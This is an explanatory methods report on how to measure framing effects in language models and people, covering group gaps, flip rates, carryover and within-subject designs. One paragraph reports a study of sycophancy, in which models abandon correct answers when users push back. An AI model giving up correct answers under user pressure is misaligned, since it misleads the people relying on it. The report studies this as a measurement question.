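# Comparing the consistency of language models and people when the test designs differ

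## Two ways to test consistency, and why models and people get different ones

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording of a question, when the wording should make no difference. Psychologists have measured framing effects in people for more than four decades. Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some compare the models' consistency with people's. But the human and model studies usually differ in design, and a study's design determines what it can measure.

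The best-known framing test is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which used short questionnaires given to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. Students read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. In the version given to 152 students, one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure option. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, while under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option, although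 in both versions it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

A *frame* is one of two or more wordings, orders or descriptions of a case, where the differences between them should not change the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" more broadly, for the decision-maker's conception of the choice, which depends partly on the wording and partly on habits, norms and character. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing designs because an experimenter can set only the wording. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) calls the relevant standard invariance, which requires that two versions people recognise as equivalent when they see them together should elicit the same preference when seen separately.

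The 50 points between 72% and 22% are a group gap, the absolute difference between the shares who say yes (here, who take the sure option) under each frame. Each student answered only one version, so the data can't show whether any individual would have switched. Suppose instead that 100 people had answered both versions, forgetting their first answer before giving the second. Of these, 22 could take the sure option both times, 28 could gamble both times, and 50 could switch from the sure option to the gamble. Or 72 could switch in that direction, 22 could switch the opposite way, and only 6 could give the same answer twice. The second pattern would be strange, but both match the percentages Tversky and Kahneman published. The flip rate, the share of paired answers that differ between the two frames, could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 94%.

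List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a methods paper on experiments in economics, describes the general problem. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be one person's answers under two conditions. The variance of the individual effects is Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)] − 2Cov[Y(1), Y(0)]. Researchers can estimate the two variances from separate groups, but they can't observe the covariance, which measures how the same person's two answers vary together, unless each person gives both answers. Tversky and Kahneman's study used a *between-subject design*, in which each participant sees one frame and the researcher compares groups. Observing the covariance requires a *within-subject design*, in which each participant answers under both frames and the researcher compares the two answers.

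To test a language model on the disease problem, a researcher sends the version about lives saved, records the answer, then opens a new conversation and sends the version about deaths. The two prompts are a *counterfactual pair*, identical except for the feature under test. The researcher sends each in a *fresh context*, a query that contains nothing from earlier queries or answers. (The reporting checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) calls separate prompts "stateless mode" and an ongoing conversation "chat mode".) If the model takes the sure option in one query and the gamble in the other, the researcher has observed a flip directly. The 1981 data contain no such observation. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on language models in communication research, counts this as an advantage because such within-subject comparisons are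 rare in real-world designs.

A recent experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, comes close to this procedure. It used an outbreak with the same 600 people and three parallel scenarios about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model answered each wording of each scenario 30 times, always in a new conversation. When the models had nothing else to read, all six chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points averaged over the four topics. The share fell from 97% to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 84% to 5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These models answered directly, without a reasoning step. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame and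 reasoning models were not, so we can't assume that reasoning models would show the same gaps. Chandramouli and Gernand reported group gaps, as Tversky and Kahneman had, although they could have counted flips because every run in a comparison used the same model.

### Why experimenters put people in separate groups

It is hard to ask a person two versions of a question without the first affecting the answer to the second. A student who has just chosen to save 200 people for certain may notice that the next question is the same one reworded, and repeat the choice for that reason alone. Any influence of the first question or answer on the second answer is called *carryover*. Because of it, the second answer no longer shows what the person would have said if they had seen that version first. Carryover doesn't necessarily eliminate a framing effect. Kahneman and Tversky state, without giving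 figures, that theirs persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes.

Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed economics and psychology experiments that used between-subject designs, within-subject designs or both, and found that the two designs sometimes give the same results and sometimes do not. They concluded that both have merits and that the choice should depend on the research question. List describes within-subject designs as relatively unpopular and cites a survey by Bellemare and colleagues of two volumes of *Experimental Economics*, in which 41 of 58 studies were between-subject. That survey covers only one economics journal, so it does not show how common each design is in framing research.

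Experimenters tend to prefer separate groups even though asking each person twice is more statistically efficient. A within-subject comparison removes stable differences between people from the estimate, and List reports that in certain cases separate groups need four to eight times as many participants to reach acceptable statistical power. Experimenters accept the larger samples to avoid assumptions they do not believe. A comparison between separate groups relies mainly on random assignment, which makes the people who see one frame comparable on average to those who see the other. Asking each person twice requires more assumptions. It can also draw attention to what is being studied, because when a single feature changes between two questions, participants may respond to it more strongly than they would in ordinary life, an effect List calls sensitization. This form of carryover is especially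 awkward for framing studies, since a participant who notices the change of wording may work out what the experiment is about.

### What a within-subject design has to assume

List identifies three assumptions that a within-subject design needs beyond those for separate groups: balanced panel, temporal stability and causal transience. People can violate any of them, while a model that answers in fresh contexts meets them almost automatically.

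In a balanced panel, every participant stays in the study for every period, and the researcher observes the outcome each time. People can break the balance by leaving or skipping the second questionnaire. List's example is an experiment by Rodemeier on what customers of a grocery delivery service would pay to offset carbon emissions. Rodemeier surveyed the same customers 10 to 11 months later but, for privacy reasons, could not match their answers to their earlier choices, so nobody can tell how far attrition affected the comparison. Models don't drop out, though a run can fail. Chandramouli and Gernand made 11,520 runs and had to exclude one, in which GPT-4o failed twice to follow the instructions. Moral questions could produce more missing answers, because a model may refuse to answer under one wording and comply under the other, leaving the researcher with only one of the two answers needed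 for the comparison.

Temporal stability means that a participant's answer under a given frame does not depend on when the researcher asks. It fails when fatigue, learning or outside news changes the answer. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students, who could open up to four information cards before each choice. The students opened all four in 54% of decisions on the first two scenarios and in 34% on the last two. Fatigue may have contributed to the drop, though the topics and wording also changed. A model does not tire between queries, and its weights, the numerical parameters set in training, stay the same however much time passes between them.

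That holds only while the provider serves the same model, and it fails mainly when the provider updates the model without notice. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of a study of moral judgment in models, warns that a general name such as "gpt-4o" may point to different versions over time and recommends identifiers that include a date. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that even matching identifiers can yield different results, because vendors can update their services during data collection. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological testing on models, holds that evidence of reliability expires with each new version, yet it also cites personality scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo that stayed stable over about four months and two versions. Sending both halves of a pair close together in time,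 and in random order, helps guard against the effects of updates.

Causal transience is usually the hardest of the three to satisfy with people. It requires that an answer depend only on the current condition, not on what else the participant has seen or expects to see. Anticipating a later condition can violate it, as can carryover from an earlier one. List illustrates carryover with an experiment by Gneezy, in which participants judged a car salesman whose lie about a car's condition cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who judged only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who judged both. A larger harm may well deserve a harsher verdict, so the two costs are not frames, but judgments of the same $250 lie still changed when participants also judged the $1,000 one.

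Experimenters have remedies for this, but each has limits. They can counterbalance, giving half of the participants one order and half the other, and then check whether the effect depends on position. They can also insert a washout period and hope that the influence of the first question fades. A longer interval also lets fatigue wear off, but it leaves more time for outside events to change people's answers. Lengthening the interval to achieve causal transience may therefore reduce temporal stability.

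A fresh context removes the conflict because the second query contains no trace of the first, so researchers don't have to wait for its effect to fade. List recommends within-subject testing without qualification only for what he calls stealth designs, in which participants do not notice that they are receiving two treatments. In his own example, sports card dealers bargained within a few hours with male and female buyers sent by the experimenter, and took them for ordinary customers. By those criteria, a model in fresh contexts is an even better candidate than the dealers, who could have remembered the earlier buyer. Researchers who send both versions to the same model are therefore using the design that List's argument would support. The problem arises when they compare the result with a human study that used separate groups.

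Stored memory is the exception to causal transience. Some chat services keep notes on a user and feed them into later conversations, so a new chat window in those services is not a fresh context. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) warns in its checklist that other chat windows and earlier conversations can spill over into a test unless the researcher disables such memory. Its experimenters used no provider memory feature, and when they wanted a model to have a past, they wrote its earlier trials into the prompt. A fresh context also does not remove the influence of training data. A famous item like the disease problem may appear in that data with both versions side by side, a possibility that Chandramouli and Gernand raise but could not test.

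Random sampling is a different kind of exception, because it can produce differing answers even when all three assumptions hold. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and then draws from them, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable option, so repeated runs agree almost perfectly, according to *From Prompts to Constructs*. At higher settings the answers vary. OpenAI's default is 1.0, and *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* reports that the company's interface accepted nothing lower for GPT-5 mini when the data were collected. If a model chooses the sure option with probability 0.72 and gets the same framing of the disease problem twice, in two fresh contexts, its answers will differ about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). People's answers also vary by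 chance, but a test that collects only one answer per person can't record that variation as a contradiction.

### Three mismatches to keep apart

A comparison between a model and people can be flawed if their tests differ in the statistic reported, the memory available or the unit studied. Correcting one of these differences does not correct the other two.

The choice of statistic matters even when the model and people answer alike. Suppose a model reproduces the 1981 percentages exactly, choosing the sure option with probability 0.72 when outcomes are described as lives saved and 0.22 when they are described as deaths. Its group gap is 50 points, the same as the students'. But if it answers the two versions independently, each in a fresh context, its paired answers will differ about 62% of the time (0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22). Comparing that 62% with the students' 50 points would make the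 model look less consistent than people, although both chose the sure option equally often under each frame.

Even if a researcher asks people both versions and computes the same flip rate for them as for the model, the people can remember their first answer and the model cannot. If remembering leads them to repeat it, they will appear more consistent than they would have otherwise. The researcher could include the first exchange in the model's prompt to give it an earlier answer to be consistent with, but a transcript in a prompt may not be equivalent to a person's memory.

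The data also differ in what they sample. Tversky and Kahneman's 307 answers came from 307 students, some of whom may have consistently preferred the gamble and others the sure thing. Three hundred runs of one model are repeated draws from a single system, and their spread reflects its sampling settings. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) notes that models tend to give answers with low variance, which can inflate standardised effect sizes because the calculation divides by a very small standard deviation. Chandramouli and Gernand faced both this sampling problem and the memory problem. They reported a percentage gap for both sides, 27 to 79 points for the models and 19 points for students who had opened at most one card. But the students answered all four scenarios in one sitting, always with the gain wordings first and with each topic in only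 one wording, while every model run started afresh. Chandramouli and Gernand declined to compare the sizes of the gaps directly.

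## Choosing the measure of inconsistency

A table with four cells shows why the group gap and the flip rate can differ so widely for the same set of answers.

A respondent who answers yes or no under frame A and again under frame B gives a pair of answers that falls into one of four cells. With many pairs, from many people or repeated runs of one model, each cell holds a share of the pairs.

| | Yes under B | No under B | Total |
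|---|---|---|---|
| Yes under A | w | x | pA |
| No under A | y | z | 1 − pA |
| Total | pB | 1 − pB | 1 |

The share who say yes is pA = w + x under frame A and pB = w + y under frame B, so pA − pB = x − y. The group gap is the absolute difference between the two kinds of reversal, |x − y|, while the flip rate is their sum, x + y. The two measures are equal only when all reversals go in the same direction. If 30% of respondents go from yes to no and another 30% go from no to yes, the group gap is zero although 60% of respondents changed their answer.

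### What separate groups reveal about flips

A study with separate groups yields pA and pB but none of the four cells. Since x + y = pA + pB − 2w, the missing quantity is w, the share who would say yes both times. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), a statistics paper on how much a treatment changes each person's outcome, gives the limits of that cell. It can't be larger than the smaller of pA and pB, because everyone in it says yes under both frames. Nor can it be smaller than pA + pB − 1, because two shares that add up to more than 100% must overlap. (When they add up to less than 100%, the lower limit is zero.) Putting the largest and smallest possible w into the formula gives the range of the flip rate:

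|pA − pB| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(pA + pB, 2 − pA − pB)

Nobody can narrow this range without further information. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) proves that the limits on reversals in one direction are attainable. The group gap fixes the difference between reversals in the two directions, so the limits on their sum are attainable too.

For the disease problem's 72% and 22%, the formula again gives a range of 50% to 94%. For 55% and 45%, the range is 10% to 100%. At the low end, 45 people in a hundred say yes both times, 45 say no both times, and 10 switch. At the high end, all 55 who say yes under A say no under B, and the other 45 switch the opposite way. A small gap therefore puts almost no limit on how many people could contradict themselves when both percentages are near 50%, but a tight limit when both are near 0% or 100%. If 98% say yes under both frames, for example,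 at most 4% can switch.

Researchers can narrow the range if they know respondents' characteristics, such as age. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* gives its limits for people who share the same recorded characteristics, so researchers can calculate them for each subgroup and then average them. Suppose half the respondents are under 40 and say yes 90% of the time under A and 50% under B, while the older half say yes 20% and 40% of the time. The overall shares are again 55% and 45%. But at least 40% of the younger respondents and 20% of the older ones must flip, and at most 60% of each group can, so the overall flip rate lies between 30% and 60% rather than 10% and 100%.

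Comparing a model's flip rate with a human group gap is therefore biased against the model, because the gap is the lowest flip rate consistent with the human data. The bias can be much larger than in the disease problem. A model that answers yes with probability 0.55 under A and 0.45 under B flips in 50.5% of pairs. People with the same percentages would have a group gap of 10 points, so the model would look about five times as inconsistent as they do.

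Sampling error aside, the mismatched comparison can still show in some cases whether the model or the people are more consistent. If a model flips less often than the human group gap, it is more consistent than those people would be if they answered both versions without carryover, because their flip rate can't be below the gap. If it flips more often than the upper limit on their flip rate, it is less consistent. A model between the two limits could be more or less consistent than they would be.

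Comparing group gaps for both models and people avoids the bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 154 to 160 answers in each condition and a human baseline gap of about 50 points. The results also show why the sign of the gap matters. In one condition the gap was −45.6 points, because the model preferred the gamble under the gain wording, the opposite of what people do. Without the sign, this gap would have looked close to the human one.

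### What a flip rate leaves out

A flip rate adds up changes in every direction, so it doesn't show whether one direction is more common. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge whether a text is biased, uses a flip rate that combines changes from unbiased to biased, from biased to unbiased, and from one direction of bias to the other. A separate binomial test then checks whether the first two are equally common. The same test would show whether x and y in the four-cell table differ by more than chance allows. A researcher with paired answers can therefore report both the total and the direction of the changes, whereas separate groups reveal only the net direction.

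The direction of a flip matters more when one of the answers is right. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user pushes back. They object that a single flip rate treats correcting an error the same as abandoning a correct answer. In about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven models, the models' ranking when users asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking when users merely challenged the answer. A flip rate measured with one kind of pushback is therefore a poor guide to a model's general consistency.

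Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* that the number of answer options also changes the result. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law, and expressed the same odds as a chance of success (the gain wording) or a chance of not succeeding (the loss wording). Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation changed category between wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it went directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the recommendation became less favourable under the loss wording, moving either from uncertain to no (1,301 comparisons) or from yes to uncertain (681).

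Either percentage could appear in a headline as the models' rate of inconsistency, but neither would be comparable with a human study that offered only yes and no, because some people who would have chosen "uncertain" must pick a side. The share who pick differently under the two frames could be well above 0.63%. A fair comparison needs the same answer options for models and people, or at least the same rule for merging them.

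### Separating the frame from chance

A respondent can also change an answer for no reason connected with the frame. Suppose that a respondent says yes to a particular item with probability a under frame A and b under frame B, and that each answer is independent of the others. The two answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse. The flip rate is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

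If the same respondent answers frame A twice, the answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This is the *repeat flip rate*, the share of paired answers that differ when a researcher asks the same frame twice. For frame B it is 2b(1 − b). The average of the two is a + b − a² − b². Subtracting that average from the flip rate gives the *excess flip rate*:

(a + b − 2ab) − (a + b − a² − b²) = a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)².

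With several respondents or items, the excess flip rate is the mean of (a − b)² across them. It is zero only if the frame leaves every probability unchanged. The table shows the calculation for four imaginary respondents.

| Yes under A | Yes under B | Group gap | Flip rate | Average repeat flip rate | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 22% | 50 points | 62.3% | 37.3% | 25 points |
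| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The respondent in the third row answers as if by tossing a coin. Half of the paired answers differ, although the frame has no effect. Without the repeat flip rate, a researcher would report that rewording the question changed the answer half the time.

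Squaring shrinks small shifts. In the second row, a shift of 10 percentage points produces an excess of only 1 point. Comparing a model's excess flip rate with a human group gap would therefore tend to favour the model, the reverse of the earlier mistake. For one model and one item, the square root of the excess equals the group gap. For a collection of respondents, the excess equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts, so it also includes the effect of frames that move some respondents one way and others the opposite way. This variance is the term in List's formula that can't be measured with separate groups.

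Chance variation differs between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers sent three models the same moral questions again days or weeks later. The repeat flip rate, the share of answers that changed, was 2.5% for the Haiku model, 1.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 14.4% for Luna. If each model flipped in 15% of pairs when the frame changed, the frame would account for nearly all the flips in the first two and almost none in Luna.

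Even without random sampling, the repeat flip rate may be above zero. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured the effect of sending a server the same requests in a different order. About 6% of answers to 500 mathematics problems changed between correct and incorrect, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% of answers to 1,140 questions from a general knowledge test. With software that made the calculations independent of how the server grouped the requests, the model reproduced every text exactly. Most researchers who use a commercial model can't choose that software, so they need to measure the repeat flip rate rather than assume it is zero.

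### Estimating the excess

To estimate the excess, a researcher needs at least two answers under each frame. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a formula for the flip rate when a model answers each of two prompts K times. It compares every answer to the first prompt with every answer to the second, for a total of K² comparisons. The repeat flip rate is calculated by comparing different runs of the same prompt. A run always agrees with itself, so including self-comparisons would make the repeat flip rate too low and the excess too high.

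Squaring the difference between the two observed shares, instead of using the pairs, overstates the effect when there are few runs. If a model says yes half the time under both frames and a researcher runs each frame five times, the two observed shares will usually differ by chance. The squared difference will average 0.10, which is an excess of 10 points when the true figure is zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared answers both across and within frames in a smaller test with 32 scenarios and three models. Each model answered every prompt three times, giving nine comparisons across frames and three within each frame. Disagreement was substantially higher across frames than within them, so chance alone doesn't explain their framing effect.

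Other studies subtract a different baseline, so their results mean something different. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Minor edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. They also ran each unedited story three times and found that the models disagreed with themselves between 4% and 13% of the time. They concluded that the effect of minor edits was largely within this noise.

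But their noise figure is higher than a repeat flip rate, because their check counted a model as consistent only if all three runs matched. For a yes/no question answered yes with probability a, three runs fail to match with probability 1 − a³ − (1 − a)³ = 3a(1 − a), which is 1.5 times the rate for two runs. They also compared each edited story with the most common of three baseline verdicts, which is steadier than a single verdict. Both choices make minor edits look more like noise than a comparison of single answers would, so the effect of minor edits may be somewhat larger than it appears. The conclusion about point of view is safer, since 24.3% is well above even the highest noise figure.

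*Framing Matters* (2026) subtracts the flip rate for paraphrases, which reword the question but keep its original framing, from the flip rate for each new framing. Descriptions coloured by values raised the flip rate 21.3 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline, and changing the time period described raised it by 8.6 points. More vivid storytelling did not raise it. The study treats the paraphrase flip rate as instability unrelated to framing. But this report defines frames more broadly, and a paraphrase counts as one because it changes wording that should not affect the answer. Subtracting its flip rate therefore removes some of the inconsistency along with the noise. The result shows whether a particular frame matters more than ordinary rewording, whereas the excess flip rate compares it with no rewording at all.

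### How memory breaks the calculation

The result (a − b)² holds only if answers are independent, and carryover can make people's answers dependent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, names one form of carryover, "consistency pressures" to answer later questions like earlier ones.

Suppose a person repeats their first answer 60% of the time and otherwise answers afresh, with the same 72% and 22% probabilities as before. The flip rate drops from 62% to 25%. If the person repeats answers equally often when the question comes back unchanged, the excess drops from 25 points to 10. The person would look far more consistent than the model, even though the wording affects their fresh answers just as much.

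Memory can also distort the excess in the other direction, because people may recognise an identical question more easily than a reworded one. The earlier respondent, who answers at random under both frames, might repeat the first answer from memory 90% of the time when the question is identical but only 50% of the time when it is reworded. If the remaining answers are random, the repeat flip rate is 5% and the flip rate is 25%. The excess is then 20 points, although the frame has no effect on a fresh answer. Subtracting the repeat flip rate corrects for chance in a model, but in people it corrects for chance and memory together, and the two can't be separated without further assumptions.

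### Ratings on a scale

Many moral studies ask for a rating, such as how wrong an action is on a scale from 1 to 7. A flip rate is a crude measure for ratings because it counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 1 to 7. Researchers more often report a standardised effect, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread).

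Within-subject studies often use a paired version, which divides the same difference by the standard deviation of each respondent's change. If the ratings have standard deviation s under both frames and the paired ratings have correlation r, the variance of the change is s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r). Hence

paired d = d / √(2(1 − r)).

If the ordinary d is 0.50 and the correlation r between the paired ratings is 0.8, the paired d is 0.50 / √0.4, or 0.79. The paired d is more than 50% larger, even though the ratings have moved by the same amount. The two measures are equal when r is 0.5, and the paired d falls to 0.35 when r is 0. Comparing a paired d for a model with an ordinary d for people can therefore overstate or understate the model's inconsistency relative to people's.

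With a model, the correlation also depends on what the researcher pairs. Repeated runs of one item in fresh contexts should be uncorrelated. If the researcher averages the runs for each item and pairs the averages, the correlation may be high, since a serious offence will get a harsh rating under either wording. The same dataset can therefore produce two paired effects of very different sizes.

The denominator causes a more basic problem when the model's answers hardly vary. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They described a medicine tried on 100 patients, saying either that 70 had improved or that 30 had not, and asked how a doctor would rate its efficacy from 1 to 7. Each of the 22 trials began in a new chat window. GPT-3.5 answered 5 in all 11 trials with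 the positive wording and 4 in all 11 with the negative wording. Separate groups of people gave average ratings of 5.2 for the positive wording and 4.6 for the negative wording.

For the model, both standard deviations are zero, so d is undefined. For people, the reported t(80) = 3.86 implies a d of about 0.85. (The paper reports recruiting 82 people, but the two human groups add up to 83. This makes almost no difference to d.) If one of GPT-3.5's eleven 5s had been a 4, its d would have been about 4.3, five times the human figure. That large d would reflect how rarely the model varied, since its average rating would have moved by only 0.9 points.

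Eleven identical answers do not prove that the model never varies. A model that departed from its usual rating in a fifth of its runs would still give the usual rating eleven times in a row about 9% of the time.

The comparison is straightforward in scale points, where the wording moved GPT-3.5's rating by 1 and people's average rating by 0.6. GPT-3.5's flip rate, by contrast, was 100%, with a repeat flip rate of zero. If the ratings were converted into yes/no answers, the result would depend on the cut-off. The model would contradict itself every time if a rating of 5 or more counted as "effective", but never if the cut-off were 4. The raw difference avoids these problems, though it can't show how many people would have changed their own rating.

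### Averages over people and items

Readers can easily mistake a difference between averages for a fact about most people. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) showed claims of the form "people judged X as more morally good than Y" to researchers and members of the public. Depending on the claim, 73% or 80% of the researchers thought it described most of the participants. The paper also reanalysed ten published studies, five of them on moral judgment, in which each participant answered under every condition. The share of participants whose own answers fitted the published pattern ranged from 3% to 50%.

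The lowest figure was for the claim that helping a distant person seems less acceptable the closer the helper is to the person left without help. The experiment had four degrees of closeness, and only 3 of 97 participants gave answers that followed the whole pattern. McManus's own earlier work had the same problem. He reported that people think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a relative, but worse of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative. In his doctoral dissertation, *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale* (McManus, 2023), he checked six datasets in which the averages showed both effects. Between 6% and 31% of the participants showed both effects individually.

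These figures don't show how common the problem is, because McManus and colleagues searched for examples of it. The claims they chose also combined several comparisons, and a participant had to match all of them. A framing study with two versions tests a simpler claim, and if the answers are yes/no, the gap between groups sets a minimum for how many people would change their answer. A gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half would switch in the direction of the gap, while a gap of 10 guarantees only a tenth. Average ratings are less informative, because a difference of 0.6 points on the rating scale might come from 60% of people moving by one point or from 20% moving by three.

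Averaging over items can hide a model's inconsistency in the same way. A model might say yes to one dilemma 90% of the time under frame A and 50% under frame B, and to another 20% of the time under A and 40% under B. Its group gap, averaged over both dilemmas, is 10 points, although the frame changed the share of yes answers by 40 points on one dilemma and by 20 points in the opposite direction on the other. The excess flip rate is 10 points if it is calculated for each dilemma and then averaged, but 1 point if it is calculated from the overall shares.

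In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that averages looked more orderly than the underlying answers. They asked five models, all with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, which made 21 pairs. They used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders, producing 12 choice sets for each model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

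In one test, Wasson and colleagues checked whether the choices in a set could come from a mixture of rankings. In such a mixture, a model can rank fairness above loyalty on some occasions and below it on others, as long as it uses a complete and consistent ranking each time. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not passed on any single set.

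Suppose, for example, that in one set a model always judges X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X. No ranking allows such a circle, so no mixture of rankings can produce it. In another set, the model makes the opposite judgment on every pair. Both sets fail, but their average passes, because it gives a probability of one half for every pair, which is what picking one of the six possible rankings at random would give. If every set passes, the average must pass too, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings.

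Some of the lost disagreement was a framing effect. The order in which a question presents two violations shouldn't affect which is worse, but in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or where its choices broke the rules of ranking. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care at the top in one order and second from the bottom in the other. Averaging the two orders would cancel the disagreement that a framing study is meant to measure, so researchers need to compare the frames for each item before averaging anything.

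## What happens when one person judges both versions

Most of the evidence on moral framing in people comes from between-subject studies, in which each person judges only one version. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The experiments covered only valence framing, in which one version describes what people stand to gain, such as lives saved, and the other describes what they stand to lose. The average effect across the between-subject studies was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation.

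For yes/no answers centred on 50%, a standard conversion turns a d of 0.50 into 61% under one frame and 39% under the other, a gap of 22 points between the groups. The original disease problem, the most famous result in the field, found 72% and 22%, a d of about 1.2, which is more than twice the average.

Even that average is probably too high. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and a large cluster of results was right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a procedure that adds hypothetical missing results until the small studies spread evenly around the average. It added 93 results and lowered d to 0.22, equivalent to about 55% against 45%. The procedure assumes that unpublished studies explain the imbalance. If small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as stronger wordings, the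 correction is too large.

The pooled figure also covers a narrower range of moral questions than its name suggests, because it is mostly about risky choices over lives. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. Scenarios with a risk of death had a d of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for those without. The difference was not significant, but only 25 effect sizes came from scenarios without that risk.

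McDonald and colleagues separately analysed within-subject studies, which came from only 19 articles, compared with 86 that used separate groups. The average within-subject effect was d = 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.89). They warn against reading this as a larger framing effect, because it is a paired d, whose size also depends on how strongly each person's two ratings correlate. It is equivalent to an ordinary d of 0.67 if the correlation is 0.5, of 0.50 if it is 0.72, and of 0.30 if it is 0.9. Carryover tends to raise the correlation, since people who repeat themselves give similar ratings. The 0.67 is therefore compatible with a framing effect that stays the same size when people see both versions, and with one that shrinks by two-fifths.

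### Why the group gap cannot settle how reliable people are

Philosophers became interested in these numbers because of a dispute about moral intuitions. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments need no supporting argument, often on the grounds that the process behind them is reliable, meaning it usually produces correct judgments. Critics, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that framing effects show the process is unreliable. If someone approves of an act under one wording and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of the answers is wrong.

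The argument depends on how often individuals contradict themselves. A person who flips on 40% of pairs must be wrong in at least 20% of their answers, because at least one of the two answers in each flipped pair is a mistake. This is only a minimum, since a person who never flips could still be wrong every time. For the disease problem, the flip rate could be anywhere from 50% to 94%, so the minimum error rate is between 25% and 47%, assuming that one of the programmes is the right choice.

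In a 2016 meta-analysis, Demaree-Cotton concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. According to McDonald and colleagues, the meta-analysis subtracted the share of people who gave an answer under one frame from the share who gave the same answer under the other, and inferred that about 80% of the intuitions did not change. They object that a difference between groups isn't the chance that a frame will change a randomly selected person's judgment. The difference is only the minimum share of people whose judgments would change, so 80% is the maximum share whose judgments could have stayed the same.

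Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argued that between-subject studies alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects or settle what those effects imply about reliability. They then ran a within-subject study of four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

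Their claim that all earlier empirical work on moral framing used between-subject designs is too strong. The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, which Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote, includes 19 articles with within-subject results. But studies in this literature mostly use separate groups, which is enough for their argument. Large carryover effects can distort within-subject results, though.

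### How the first answer pulls the second

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) studied whether expertise protects people from framing. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Because of the way they arranged the questions, their data also show how answering under one frame affects the answer under the other.

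Each participant answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one describing the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. The stories also differed, with one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and the other about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. The order was random, so the first answers form an ordinary between-subject experiment. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly larger for philosophers, at 47 points against 40, but chance could easily account for the difference.

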